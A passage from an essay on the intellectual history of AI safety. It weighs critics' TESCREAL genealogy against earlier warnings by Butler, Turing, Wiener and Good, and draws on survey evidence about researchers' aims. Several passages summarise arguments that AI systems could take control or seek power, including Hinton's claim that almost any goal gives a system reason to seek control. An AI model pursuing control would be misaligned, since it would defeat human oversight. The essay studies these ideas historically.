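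Torres's answer also limits what the TESCREAL label can show. If the label only records where ideas came from, nobody can use it to infer what a safety researcher believes now. Yet Torres also uses it for living people who want a posthuman future. Brennan points out that many effective altruists accept the arguments for worrying about advanced AI without accepting transhumanism or Extropianism. They may owe the argument to Extropians, but that doesn't make them TESCREALists in the sense of wanting a posthuman future.

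In *TESCREALism. Has The Silicon Valley Ruling Class Gone To Crazy Town?*, R. U. Sirius, a writer long associated with transhumanism, asked Torres whether many people really believe in the whole bundle. Sirius planned to poll the magazine's readers and veterans of transhumanist culture. That poll would have the same flaw as the FTX list, since one would expect to find believers among the readers of a magazine about the singularity.

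### Which links pass

A weaker version of Claim 1 holds. Extropians, singularitarians, Rationalists and the founders of longtermism shared enough people and ideas that a historian can treat them as one milieu. Effective altruism joined that milieu partway through its history, and only in part. Including Cosmism adds one person to this history but no separate influence.

For AI safety's own institutions, a link passes if somebody's actions changed and a document or a witness shows why. Yudkowsky's writing persuaded Tallinn, who paid for new institutes. People in the same community helped to change Karnofsky's mind, and Open Philanthropy's funding followed. Bostrom's institute trained or employed people who later decided which safety research got grants. Without these links the field would probably have started later and looked quite different. Goertzel's job, the shared office and the invention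 of "AGI" are not enough on their own, because one would expect each of them among acquaintances. The investments in DeepMind and Anthropic mainly changed which companies could afford to build AI.

The influence is also easier to prove for 2015 than for today. According to *A genealogy of AI safety*, government money overtook philanthropy around 2023, and Britain's AI Security Institute alone accounts for $159 million of the grants the paper itemises. The connection to the older community continued, since its members advised governments and took jobs in the new institutes. But those institutes answer to ministers, who have their own reasons for worrying about cyberattacks and biological weapons. A historian who wants to trace those reasons to the Extropian list will have to show who brought them to the ministers.

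## Evidence from ancestors left out of the story

People worried about losing control of machines long before the Extropians set up an email list. Other histories of the subject often mention the novelist Samuel Butler, the mathematicians Alan Turing and Norbert Wiener, the statistician I. J. Good and the computer scientist Bill Joy. None of them is famous for eugenics, so if the critics chose AI safety's ancestors for their bad reputations, we would expect them to leave these five out.

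### Five earlier warnings

In June 1863 a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, printed a letter by Butler, a young sheep farmer who had been reading Darwin. He argued that machines were evolving far faster than animals and would eventually keep us much as we keep horses and dogs. He called on people to destroy every machine immediately, though how far he was joking is unclear. He reworked the letter for *Erewhon* (1872), a satire about a country that had destroyed many of its machines.

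Turing mentioned *Erewhon* in a lecture in about 1951. He said that thinking machines would not die and could sharpen their wits by talking to one another, so people should expect them to take control at some stage. *Mocking AI Panic*, an article from 2015, points out that he thought such machines were "remote" but "not astronomically remote". He expected them within a thousand years, if they came at all.

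Wiener, who founded cybernetics, published a more technical warning in *Science* in 1960. He argued that a machine may act so fast that people notice a mistake only after the damage is done, so its makers must be sure that the purpose they give it is the one they really want. He cited a program that had learned to beat its author, Arthur Samuel of IBM, at draughts. Samuel replied in the same journal a few months later that machines have no will of their own and only carry out their programmers' intentions.

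Good had worked with Turing on German naval codes during the Second World War. In a 1965 paper he imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that far surpassed any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so this machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good called this an "intelligence explosion". He wrote that the first such machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

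Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, warned in *Wired* in 2000 that the products of genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics might copy themselves. A single accident could then spread everywhere, he argued, whereas a bomb explodes only once. He wanted people to give up the most dangerous lines of research.

### What the critics include and omit

Torres knows most of this history. In *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life*, a history of existential risk research, Beard and Torres (2024) mention Butler's letter, cite Good's paper and quote Joy. They also credit Jack Williamson's 1947 story "With Folded Hands" with first describing machines that destroy humanity because their values are wrong. In *Human Extinction*, Torres (2024) devotes 542 pages to the history of the idea of extinction, starting with the Presocratic philosophers.

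The shorter works are much more selective. The Truthdig article uses the phrase "intelligence explosion" without crediting Good, and says that people began to worry as AGI got closer. That can't be true of Wiener and Good, who wrote when the best programs were playing draughts.

In *AI Safety, Explained*, Torres (2026) says the field began when members of the early TESCREAL movement realised that the technologies they wanted could be dangerous, and Yudkowsky then concentrated on superintelligence. Torres presents Joy as the man who proposed a ban, which Bostrom and Yudkowsky found unacceptable. Yet Beard and Torres had written that scientists had already identified a threat from AI by the early 2000s, and they cited Good as evidence. Butterfield would have recognised the pattern, in which historians include awkward details in a long work but tell a simpler story when they abridge it.

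Gebru and Torres's 2024 paper is about why companies race to build AGI, so it didn't need to list everyone who feared the result. The omission does matter in *AI Safety, Explained*, because its subject is where the safety field came from.

Seth Lazar complained more broadly about neglected strands in the history of AI, and he also called the TESCREAL account polemical. Torres replied to Religion News Service that the term is fairly new and increasingly used, and that there is good reason to be upset about a movement this powerful and often racist. That reply does not address the neglected strands.

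Torres's challenge to Lazar, to tell the story of the AGI race without all seven ideologies, is a better reply, but it could show at most that the seven are necessary. A history might need all of them as well as the proposal for the 1956 Dartmouth workshop, which expressed the hope of making machines simulate every feature of intelligence. In 1965 the economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man could do. Building AGI was a normal ambition among AI researchers a generation before the Extropians, although it went out of fashion in between.

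Eli Sennesh, a researcher at Vanderbilt University, and James Hughes, who runs the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, argued in their 2023 essay "Conspiracy Theories, Left Futurism, and the Attack on TESCREAL" that the critics also leave out the progressive wing of each of the seven philosophies. They wrote that condemning all seven discourages the left from thinking about future technology just when it needs to. They were still contesting the acronym in 2025, on the Bungacast episode *Are We Living in Fast Times*. Hughes has a stake in this because he wrote a book in favour of a democratic, left-leaning transhumanism.

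Sennesh and Hughes are right that the progressive wing exists. Haldane and Bernal, the early writers on remaking the human body, both became Communists. But this does little to weaken the claim that transhumanism descends from eugenics, because eugenics had a progressive wing too. Sidney Webb, who helped found the London School of Economics, worried in print that the wrong people were having children, and the eugenicist Julian Huxley believed in government planning. A left-wing transhumanist could have inherited eugenic ideas from either man. Sennesh and Hughes's point is a stronger objection to the view that all seven movements share a single politics. Their charge of conspiracy thinking goes too far, since emails and grant records document many of the links.

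### The same names as a line of prophets

People who worry about AI have quoted the omitted ancestors to support their own case. PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to developing the most powerful AI systems, has a web page that quotes Turing, Butler and Good alongside Geoffrey Hinton, whose research on neural networks underlies today's systems. A visitor to the page might think that wise people had been giving the same warning for 160 years.

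Butler followed his 1863 letter with an 1865 piece that treated machines as extra limbs through which humans were becoming more highly developed, a view close to transhumanism. *darwin among the machines*, a blog post about the letter, notes that transhumanists and Extropians have since taken up his idea that people are building their own evolutionary successors. A hostile historian could have started the TESCREAL lineage with him.

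Good fits even less well. He opened his 1965 paper by saying that the survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine. He was then nearer to the accelerationists than to PauseAI. Late in life he changed his mind and suspected that "survival" should have been "extinction", but the passage people usually quote comes from the 1965 paper, when he still wanted the machine built soon.

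Hear This Idea's *Thomas Moynihan on the History of Existential Risk* is a friendlier and more scholarly history. It presents the recognition of existential risk as a "dramatic and revealing turning point in the history of ideas". The subtitle of Moynihan's book is "How Humanity Discovered Its Own Extinction", and "discovered" is Whiggish because people can only discover what is there. The word is fair for asteroids, but using it for superintelligence assumes that the risk is real, which is what people are arguing about.

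Even one historian can find different ancestors by asking a different question, as SJ Beard did with different co-authors. Beard and Torres looked for the start of a unified field and found Bostrom's 2002 article on existential risks. In *A Brief History of Existential Risk*, Beard and Bronson (2023) looked for people who had tried to avert disasters, and told a seventy-five-year story about nuclear weapons, environmental breakdown and disruptive technologies.

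### Which of the five changed anything

The critics can fairly reply that the organised field developed through the transhumanists, and that a history of what caused AI safety can leave out people who anticipated its ideas but influenced nobody who acted on them.

Joy's case supports the critics. He wrote that his worry began in 1998 with a conversation in a hotel bar with Ray Kurzweil, who gave him part of a forthcoming book. Torres counts Kurzweil among the TESCREALists, so Joy belongs in the critics' genealogy, not in a rival one.

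Turing clearly knew of Butler's book, since he named it. But he took little more from it than an illustration, and his argument about machines that learn would hold without it.

It is harder to say whether Wiener counts as an ancestor. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024), in *Views on AI aren't binary*, write that alignment research has roots in control-theory problems of the mid-twentieth century, while its present community is largely motivated by existential risk. "Roots" could mean that later researchers inherited the problem from earlier ones, or only that it had come up before. Hardly anyone seems to have built on Wiener's warning in the following decades.

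Good is the best test of the critics' reply, because Yudkowsky and Bostrom both cite him. Bostrom quoted his argument in the 2005 history of transhumanism and again in *Superintelligence*, and Yudkowsky put "intelligence explosion" in the title of a 2013 paper. The phrase is unusual and they use it in Good's sense, so his wording certainly reached them. Both also rely on the argument. Bostrom could cut Huxley from his books and lose nothing, but if he cut Good's loop of machines designing better machines, he would have to rebuild his discussion of how fast a superintelligence might emerge.

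Although there is strong evidence that Good shaped the argument, the evidence that he started the worry is weak. Those citations come from after both men had formed their views. Vinge, whom Yudkowsky credits with the idea of the singularity, quoted Good in a well-known 1993 essay. But he had been writing about the singularity for about ten years by then, and may have found Good after he started, much as Bostrom found Huxley. A letter or notebook of Vinge's from before 1983 might show whether he had already read Good.

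The critics' reply therefore holds for institutions. For thirty-five years nobody founded one on Good's proviso about docility, and then a former Extropian did. But the transhumanists were passing on an idea that others had originated. If missionaries bring smallpox vaccine to an island, its vaccination programme exists because of them, but a historian who wants to explain the vaccine itself still has to go back to Edward Jenner.

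A determined critic could also link I. J. Good to eugenics, since he was a statistician and Galton, who coined the term "eugenics", helped to found modern statistics. The same reasoning would link every insurance company to eugenics, because insurers rely on statistics too.

### How Russell, Hinton and Bengio came to worry

Three of the best-known computer scientists who now warn about AI built their careers independently of the Extropians. Their accounts of how they came to worry help show how much that older community mattered.

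Stuart Russell of Berkeley dates his interest to the first edition of his textbook with Peter Norvig, in which they asked what would happen if AI succeeded. The book appeared in the mid-1990s, several years before Yudkowsky founded his institute. In *Human Compatible* (2019), Russell describes realising on the Paris Metro that AI ought to serve the quality of human experience. He also relies heavily on Wiener's point about putting the right purpose into a machine.

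Russell also knew of the other tradition by then. The 2009 edition of his textbook discussed Good and referred readers to Yudkowsky on "friendly AI". In 2014 he published a warning with the physicists Stephen Hawking, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek, and Tegmark helped to found the Future of Life Institute the same year. Russell praised *Superintelligence* on its cover, and Open Philanthropy gave about $5.5 million to start his research centre in 2016. He came to the question on his own, but his contacts probably affected when he made it his main work, and their funding certainly affected how much of it he could do.

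Hinton had heard the argument from Bostrom in person. The *New Yorker* reported in 2015 that he told Bostrom he didn't expect human-level AI before 2070, and that he expected governments to use it to terrorise people. When Bostrom asked why he continued the research, Hinton said that the prospect of discovery was too sweet, and he carried on for eight more years.

In 2023 Geoffrey Hinton left Google and said he had changed his mind about AI. He had always assumed that it would improve by becoming more like the brain. Now he thought that digital systems might already learn in a better way, because thousands of copies can share what each has learned. He had expected AI to surpass human intelligence in thirty to fifty years, and he cut that estimate to between five and twenty.

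Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal tells a similar story about the months after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. He had thought that machines with human abilities were decades away. He too had come across the argument earlier, since he had praised *Human Compatible* on its cover and spoken at a 2017 Future of Life Institute conference.

A respected scientist may prefer to credit the evidence, rather than a blogger, for changing his mind, so these accounts need some care. But the *New Yorker* conversation and the book cover date from before either man changed course, and they don't depend on his memory. They show that both men had encountered the argument years earlier and that it had little visible effect on them in those years. The release of much better systems looks like a common cause, because both men changed course soon after it and within a few months of each other.

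The older community may still have supplied some of the reasoning. In the quotation that PauseAI displays, Hinton says that almost any goal gives a system a reason to seek more control, so it may adopt control as a goal of its own. Bostrom and the researcher Steve Omohundro had published versions of that argument years earlier. Hinton could have worked it out alone, since it isn't difficult once somebody asks the question.

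### Without the Extropians

Without Max More and the Extropian list, people would almost certainly still have worried about controlling AI, because several had already done so, some of them independently. But they would probably have organised much later.

The long gap after 1965 is the main evidence that mainstream researchers were not going to start a safety field by themselves. Wiener had published in a leading scientific journal and Good had worked out the argument, yet no institute followed. Russell asked the question in his textbook, then spent most of the next two decades on other research. In 2008 and 2009 the main American society of AI researchers convened a panel on the long-term future of AI, partly because of public talk about the singularity, and its members were mostly sceptical about an intelligence explosion.

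The cases of Hinton and Bengio suggest that AI safety would have started by about 2023 at the latest, if the same systems had existed by then. They might not have, since OpenAI's founders had read Bostrom, and the community that spread the worry also helped to produce the systems that frightened Hinton. But Hinton's students made the breakthrough in image recognition in 2012, and researchers at Google published the design behind modern language models in 2017. Even without OpenAI, someone would probably have built alarming systems within a few years. A reasonable guess is that the field would have started between 2015 and 2025 instead of in 2000.

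It might also have looked more like the campaign against nuclear weapons. Beard and Torres describe a tradition of "concerned scientists" who warned the public about their own subjects. Veterans of the Manhattan Project started the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in 1945, and many such scientists wanted much more government control. Einstein called for a supranational body with sole authority over nuclear weapons. Hinton and Bengio belong to this type. Researchers like them might have asked early on whether anyone should build superintelligence, whereas Bostrom and Yudkowsky started by asking how to build it safely, because the future they hoped for depended on it. (Yudkowsky now wants governments to shut the work down, so a starting point is not a life sentence.)

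The transhumanists clearly influenced how the field described the stakes. Bostrom's 2002 article divided existential disasters into four kinds, including "crunches", in which humanity survives but can never become posthuman. A thousand centuries of contented human life might count as a catastrophe under that definition. Neither Wiener nor Good had proposed anything like this. Cremer and Kemp (2024), in *Democratising Risk*, call this way of thinking the "techno-utopian approach" and object that most people don't share its transhumanist, utilitarian and longtermist assumptions.

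Large estimates of future lives are less distinctive than they seem. In the 1980s, the astronomer Carl Sagan argued against nuclear war by estimating that 500 trillion people might yet live if humanity lasted another ten million years on Earth. The Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick had already called human extinction the greatest conceivable crime from a utilitarian point of view. Without the Extropians, someone could still have connected AI with future generations, but probably not with digital minds around distant stars.

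Another version of the worry would have put politics first. Pueyo (2018), in *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence*, traces the usual framing to a 2001 work by Yudkowsky. In this framing the first superintelligence will be either friendly or hostile, depending on the goals its programmers give it, so the danger is a technical one. Pueyo, an ecologist in Barcelona, imagined instead that engineers had solved the technical problem and that superintelligent systems served companies in an almost unregulated market. What a company has left to grow with is roughly:

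retained earnings = output − wages − payments to owners and lenders − depreciation − taxes

In Pueyo's scenario, companies that keep more of what they earn can grow faster, so competition rewards those that cut everything they pay out. Wages fall to subsistence or disappear. Then companies that pay nothing to human owners outgrow those that pay dividends, and the rich lose their income as well. People lose control of the economy even though no programmer has made a mistake. Pueyo had read Bostrom, so the paper can't show what would have appeared without Bostrom, but it does show that someone could keep the fear of superintelligence and drop nearly all the transhumanism.

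### A rule to fix in advance

A historian who wants to be fair could decide who counts as an ancestor before looking at anyone's reputation. One workable rule would be to name a particular idea or institution, then include every person or group if there is good evidence that its builders would have thought or acted differently without them.

The historian must first name the idea or institution being traced, because ideas and institutions have different ancestors. "AI safety" covers both the several institutes that Jaan Tallinn helped to create and an argument that Good helped to shape. The historian should also test every candidate, publish those who failed as well as those who passed, as Harris did for AI rights, and go back equally far along each branch. Otherwise the historian could easily stop at Good on one branch and continue to Galton on another.

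On the evidence so far, the institutions' ancestors would include Yudkowsky, Bostrom, Tallinn and the Extropian milieu. Vinge and Good would be included for the argument about an intelligence explosion, and some eugenic writer for Bostrom's paragraph on fertility. Huxley and Butler would not qualify, so each side would lose one of its favourite ancestors. Wiener would remain a candidate until somebody found out whether Russell had read him before writing the textbook.

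## Evidence from surveys and stated aims

We can't infer what an institution's staff want now from its ancestry. Claim 3, that eugenic attitudes persist in the TESCREAL cluster, is about living people, and the critics attribute two motives to them. One is contempt for people they consider less intelligent, as in Bostrom's old email. The other is a wish for a posthuman species to take over from humanity, which Torres considers a more extreme form of eugenics. Somebody could easily have one without the other. Torres has lately written mostly about the second, and argues that it is part of the safety field's central idea.

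### The argument that alignment means utopia

"Alignment" is the field's word for getting an AI system to pursue the goals that people intend. In September 2026, in *AI Safety, Explained*, Torres argued that it has traditionally meant something much stranger:

1. In 2002 Bostrom introduced the term "existential risk" for any event that would prevent a cosmic utopia full of digital posthumans.
2. The alignment problem is the problem of ensuring that a superintelligence does not cause an existential catastrophe.
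3. An aligned superintelligence is therefore one that brings the utopia about, and a misaligned one is any that fails to.
4. Posthumans would replace biological humans in this utopia, so the field's ultimate aims are broadly "pro-extinctionist".

Step 1 leaves out half of Bostrom's definition. He defined an existential risk as one where an adverse outcome would either "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent ...". The first half covers everyone dying, and Bostrom listed a badly programmed superintelligence among the disasters that could cause this. Someone who only wanted their grandchildren to grow up would have good reason to prevent such a disaster.

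Torres could reply that Bostrom's definition refers to "intelligent life" and not to humans in particular, so a universe of thriving machines with no humans left might not count as a disaster. The second half of the definition also supports Torres, since it covers "crunches", in which humanity survives but never becomes posthuman.

Even on Torres's version of the definition, step 3 doesn't follow from step 2. A surgeon who takes care to preserve a patient's fertility isn't trying to make her pregnant. A superintelligence that ran the railways and otherwise left people alone would not cause an existential catastrophe, as long as people could still choose a posthuman future later.

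The argument does work if we add the premise that the first superintelligence will settle the whole future by itself. Such a machine would either bring about a good future or rule it out. Yudkowsky believed something close to this in the 2000s. In 2004 he proposed that the first superintelligence should carry out what humanity would want if people knew more and thought faster, and Torres quotes him on the "glorious transhumanist future" he hoped for. Torres limits the claim to AI safety "as traditionally conceived" by researchers like Yudkowsky, and with that limit it reasonably describes what some of the founders wanted.

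Another writer who knows the community well partly agrees. *Varieties of Doom* describes LessWrong as driven by the quest to defeat death, and lists missing out on immortality as one of several kinds of doom. Because it is only one of several, even on this account someone can fear extinction without wanting to live forever.

By November, Torres was warning in *The Media Is Failing Us* (2026) about a superintelligence "aligned" with the TESCREAL worldview. That wording makes the extra assumption easier to see. A system that can be aligned with the TESCREAL worldview could presumably also be aligned with the Catholic bishops' worldview, and would then do what the bishops wanted. Torres may be right to worry about who will choose the values, but that worry is about the people in charge, not what alignment means.

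Torres adds that the article describes what Torres believed as a member of the movement from 2009 to 2019. This is good evidence about one insider, and probably about some of Torres's friends. But many of today's researchers arrived after Torres left.

### How researchers use the word now

In 2018 Paul Christiano, who then worked on alignment at OpenAI, defined an AI as aligned with its operator if it is trying to do what the operator wants, and many researchers have adopted this definition. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, a history of the field, similarly calls a system aligned if it behaves according to the values of a particular entity. *Six Thoughts on AI Safety* states more bluntly that alignment is about "robust reasonable compliance" and not about loving humanity. Alignment in Christiano's sense does not require anyone to become posthuman, and a program that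 kept a bakery's accounts exactly as the baker wished would qualify.

*What Is AI Safety?* (2025) defines the field still more broadly, as any effort to prevent or reduce harm from AI, including work on bias, misinformation and privacy. The definition is partly a proposal about what the field should become, so it is weaker evidence of what researchers already think.

Yudkowsky's own institute now argues mainly from the risk of extinction. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025), an introduction that Yudkowsky co-wrote, predicts that superintelligence built with anything like current methods would kill everyone. But Bensinger and colleagues wrote it to persuade the public and governments, and it would be foolish to open with uploading minds for that purpose. The document shows which reason they think will persuade people, and they may have other reasons.

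In *Suicidal Compassion*, Hendrycks (2026), who directs the Center for AI Safety, warned that utilitarians at AI companies imagine a cosmos full of blissful AIs and might risk human extinction to get it. This helps Torres's case, because a prominent safety researcher believes that some people at the companies have the motive Torres describes. But Hendrycks regards that motive as a danger to humanity, so not everyone in AI safety shares it.

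### Surveys on the far future and digital minds

The best recent figures on effective altruists come from *EA Survey 2024 Cause Prioritization* (Pedersen and Moss, 2025), in which about 1,850 people rated how much of the movement's resources each cause should get. AI risks tied with global health and poverty for first place, and 35% of respondents called AI risks a top priority.

The survey also asked whether people agreed that effects on the very long-term future are the most important consideration in doing good. The average answer was neutral, but one group tended to agree and another tended to disagree. Respondents were mildly sceptical of the statement that most of the expected value in the future comes from the experiences of digital minds or other non-biological beings, and their answers peaked at "strongly disagree" and at "neither agree nor disagree".

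The statement about digital minds comes closest to the cosmic utopia Torres describes, and effective altruists on average don't accept it. Even agreeing with it wouldn't show that someone wants to replace humanity, because they could expect digital minds to matter enormously and still want humans to live alongside them.

Torres can point to other results in the same survey. People who agreed with these two statements also tended to give AI risks a higher priority. Those who rated AI risks highly wanted to give almost twice as much to "longtermist" causes as other respondents. But the survey's label for that category was "Longtermist (including global catastrophic risks)", so a person who expected AI to kill them within ten years would naturally choose it too.

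AE Studio, a technology company that also does alignment research, found less support for longtermism when it surveyed about 250 effective altruists who spent more than five hours a week on a particular cause. *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* reports that only about 25% thought longtermist causes should be the movement's primary focus, while about 45% disagreed. In the comments, a researcher who works on the EA Survey objected to calling the movement lukewarm. He argued that the EA Survey, which is larger, showed a divided movement in which the most engaged members favoured work on AI and biosecurity. On either reading, many effective altruists don't put the far future first.

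### Questions that nobody seems to have asked

None of the EA Survey's eight statements about ideas mentions transhumanism or genetic enhancement. AE Studio surveyed about 125 alignment researchers, and *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* (Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop, 2024) reports nothing on either subject. No recent survey of AI safety researchers seems to have asked whether they want a posthuman future.

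LessWrong's surveys come closer, but they are old or small. *2022 Survey Results* reports only 186 respondents for that year, compared with 3,083 in 2016. The Brain Preservation Foundation's *Interest in cryonics from the Less Wrong 2016 survey* says the 2016 survey asked about cryonics, Ettinger's idea of freezing the dead. That survey also asked about genetically modifying one's children. Most of those who answered said they would consider it for at least one reason, but that reason could have been a fatal disease, and many LessWrong readers have never worked on AI safety.

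In 2026 Torres wrote that nearly everyone in Silicon Valley is a transhumanist. A reader guessed that the share was 5 to 10% among adults there and under 20% among technology company employees. Neither had any data. Torres said that transhumanism is so common in Silicon Valley that people don't bother to announce it, just as nobody announces that the Earth is round. But nearly everyone would say the Earth is round if a pollster asked, so the comparison gives no reason to expect a survey to miss widespread transhumanism.

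A useful survey would ask safety researchers whether a million safe and comfortable years without posthumans would be a catastrophe, as Bostrom's definition implies. Someone who works on AI safety only to keep people alive would call that outcome a success. The LessWrong survey would be an easy place to start. It still runs, and the organiser of the latest one published a draft for comments, *2025 Unofficial LW Community Census Request for Comments* (2025), with fifteen questions about probabilities and seven about politics.

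### Intelligence, compassion and reasons for worry

The surveys offer a little more evidence about contempt for the less intelligent. AE Studio asked both of its samples which one quality most makes a person effective, and then how they thought their colleagues would answer. Both groups overestimated by about 2.5 times how much their colleagues valued high intelligence. Gebru and Torres say that a preoccupation with IQ is pervasive in the TESCREAL community, and its members seem to believe something similar about one another. Either they are wrong about their colleagues, or some of them gave a more modest answer than they believed.

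Alignment researchers also scored high on a compassion scale, which includes care for vulnerable people. Berg and colleagues found that about 55% were politically progressive and only four called themselves conservative. This is weak evidence against claim 3, because Sidney Webb would probably also have scored high on compassion and counted as progressive.

A later poll, CaML's *What is the alignment community thinking*, covered values more directly. It collected 1,444 votes across 15 questions on the Effective Altruism Forum. CaML is a group that wants AI systems to have compassion for all sentient beings, and 89% of voters on one question agreed that developers should promote compassion in AI systems, though that is a hard statement to oppose. Another question was whether AI safety neglects non-human suffering. One respondent who thought so complained that many key players are "explicitly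 anthropocentrists", which is nearly the opposite of Torres's complaint. This is only one anonymous remark, and CaML's separate panel of 14 researchers wouldn't settle the matter either, because about half of them specialised in animals, digital minds or extreme suffering.

Surveys of AI researchers in general provide more evidence about reasons for worry. In late 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences, and the median respondent gave AI a 5% chance of causing human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of control. When respondents rated particular scenarios, 86% were seriously concerned about false information such as deepfakes, more than about any other scenario. Those answers are three years old, and AI has improved greatly since then.

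Severin Field's 2025 survey of 111 AI experts bears more directly on inheritance. He found that 78% thought technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but only 21% had heard of "instrumental convergence", the older community's name for an argument Hinton also makes about AI seeking control. Many therefore shared this concern without having heard one of that community's main terms. They could have absorbed the argument without its name, but the result makes it harder to assume that everyone who worries about AI has inherited the Extropians' outlook.

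### Shared assumptions and individual beliefs

Ozy Brennan offers a way to accept part of Torres's account without attributing the same motive to everyone. Brennan asks us to imagine explaining American politics to a medieval peasant. The peasant would notice that Republicans and Democrats, who seem to agree about very little, both think citizens should choose leaders by voting, people may criticise those in power, and the same laws should apply to everybody. We would call this shared outlook "liberal democracy".

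Yudkowsky and Andreessen also both assume that human minds aren't unique, that the future will soon become very strange, and that intelligent beings descended from humanity should spread to other stars. Brennan thinks the TESCREAL label can help outsiders notice these shared assumptions. But a debate can rest on assumptions that some participants reject. For example, an effective altruist can fear AI without being a transhumanist. Brennan complains that Torres rarely distinguishes the debate's assumptions from each person's beliefs.

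This distinction also helps with the problem that TESCREAL covers both people who want to stop AGI and people who want to speed it up. Torres told Religion News Service that the two camps differ about timing, since many effective altruists think society isn't ready for superintelligence and accelerationists think it is. If so, their shared hopes can't explain why they want opposite things now. Similarly, liberal democracy helps explain why American parties hold elections, but not why a farmer in Iowa votes Republican.

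We can check what does explain it by separating the hope for a posthuman future from the belief that AGI would be deadly.

| | Thinks AGI would be deadly | Doesn't think so |
|---|---|---|
| **Hopes for a posthuman future** | Yudkowsky now: stop until someone can make it safe | Yudkowsky in 2000, and accelerationists: build it soon |
| **Has no such hope** | Torres: stop, perhaps permanently | An investor who only wants a return: build it |

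Yudkowsky kept hoping for posthumans but turned against building superintelligence when he came to think it was dangerous. Torres gave up that hope and also supports a moratorium. In both cases, the belief about danger determines whether the person wants to stop development, so we can't infer someone's position on stopping from their hope for posthumans.

The hope does help explain what they would want once the safety problem was solved. Yudkowsky would welcome a safe superintelligence, whereas Torres might never want one. The TESCREAL account therefore better explains what some safety researchers hope to do with a solution than why they are looking for one.

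Whether their hope is "pro-extinctionist" depends on whether being replaced by digital copies counts as extinction, a philosophical question that no survey can answer. Torres thinks that our species would be gone. Brennan, who calls Yudkowsky one of the most anti-death people they have ever met, thinks that an upload with someone's memories, personality and preferences could still be that person, so people could survive even if everyone uploaded.

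### What surveys miss

People rarely list an assumption among their reasons if they have never thought to question it. A safety researcher might sincerely say that she wants to prevent deaths without noticing that she also assumes machines can have minds. Direct questions about such assumptions would help, especially if surveyors also asked people far from the field, such as nurses, who may have picked up the same assumptions from films.

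People willing to play down a link to effective altruism, as in the forum posts that Ahmed described, might also hide their views in a survey. Respondents to AE Studio's survey also predicted their group's answers, which offers a partial check because people may be franker about their colleagues than about themselves. The effective altruists predicted that more than 40% of their group would want longtermist causes to come first, but only about 25% said they did. They may have misjudged one another, or some may have hidden their own views.

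Surveys also count every respondent equally, while a few founders and donors decide much of what the field does. Only about 22 of the alignment researchers in AE Studio's sample, or about 18%, said they led an organisation or helped to lead one. Rethink Priorities' *Meta Coordination Forum 2024 Talent Need Survey* reached 25 people at a gathering for effective altruist leaders, but it covered funding and hiring.

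For the most powerful people, public statements may be the best available evidence of their aims. Torres notes that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has written that superintelligence will let people radically change their biology and even upload their minds, perhaps within eight years. A prediction isn't necessarily a wish, but Amodei's hopes matter more to what Anthropic builds than the survey answers of a hundred junior researchers. His statements are much weaker evidence of why any of those researchers took the job.

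## Evidence from applying the method to other movements

We can test a method for tracing ancestry on cases where we already have a good idea of the answer. Several respectable fields certainly had eugenicists among their founders, and some hostile lineages are almost certainly wrong. If the reasoning that leads from Galton to AI safety would also lead us to accept all of these lineages, we can't learn much from it.

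### Statistics kept the tools

Galton developed regression and correlation largely because he wanted to measure heredity. He compared the heights of parents and their grown-up children, and found that the children of very tall parents were on average closer to ordinary height. Karl Pearson, who gave correlation its modern mathematical form, became the first Galton Professor of Eugenics at University College London in 1911, a post Galton had funded in his will. Ronald Fisher took over the chair in 1933. He had introduced the term "variance" in a 1918 paper on why relatives resemble one another, and he ended his main book on evolution with several chapters on human societies and the fertility of their social classes.

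Gebru and Torres know about this history, and DAIR's page for their paper recommends Aubrey Clayton's article on how eugenics shaped statistics.

Later statisticians inherited tools, journals and a university department from these men. It is harder to show that eugenics affected the tools themselves. The sociologist Donald MacKenzie tried to do so in *Statistics in Britain, 1865–1930* (1981), using a quarrel between Pearson and his former assistant Udny Yule. They disagreed about how to measure the association between two things that come in categories, such as whether smallpox patients had been vaccinated and whether they survived. Yule used a simple formula based on the counts. Pearson preferred to treat the categories as slices of a continuous quantity, which gave him a figure he could compare with the correlation for height. MacKenzie argued that Pearson wanted this comparison because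 he hoped to show that people inherit mental traits as strongly as physical ones. Yule, who had no interest in eugenics, did not need such a figure.

This is a good argument because Yule provides a comparison. He had similar training and worked on the same problem, but he didn't share Pearson's eugenic aims and chose a different formula. But the historian Eileen Magnello disputed how much of Pearson's work eugenics explains. She pointed out that he developed much of his early statistics to help the zoologist W. F. R. Weldon, who was measuring shrimps and crabs.

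Most statisticians eventually dropped the eugenics. Someone who uses Pearson's chi-squared test to check whether hiring software discriminates against Black applicants isn't continuing his eugenic programme. The field also had other ancestors, including the astronomers who contributed the method of least squares and William Gosset, who devised the t-test while working for the Guinness brewery. Anyone who wrote a history running only from Galton to Fisher would be choosing ancestors for their bad reputation.

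### Demography and family planning

Eugenicists did even more to build British demography. *Demography and the rise, apparent fall, and resurgence of eugenics* (Sear, 2021) describes how the Eugenics Society set up the Population Investigation Committee in 1936. The committee started the journal *Population Studies* and still runs it. The society also lobbied for the 1938 law under which officials began to record a mother's age and number of previous births.

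Sear is a demographer, so she has no obvious reason to exaggerate eugenicists' influence on her field. She relies on earlier histories of these organisations, which record who founded them, who joined and what they asked the government for. She also includes people who complicate the story, such as Lancelot Hogben, a strong opponent of eugenics who headed the department of social biology at the London School of Economics. One historian of the field credits his department with making demography independent of eugenics.

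Sear also doesn't need the broad definition of eugenics that Torres uses, because the founders of the Population Investigation Committee belonged to the Eugenics Society. She rejects that definition because a label that covers both a couple's decision about a pregnancy and the Nazi gas chambers is in danger of becoming worthless.

After the Second World War, demographers gradually abandoned the aim of breeding better people but kept the data and the institutions. As late as 1961, Louis Henry published his foundational work on natural fertility in *Eugenics Quarterly*.

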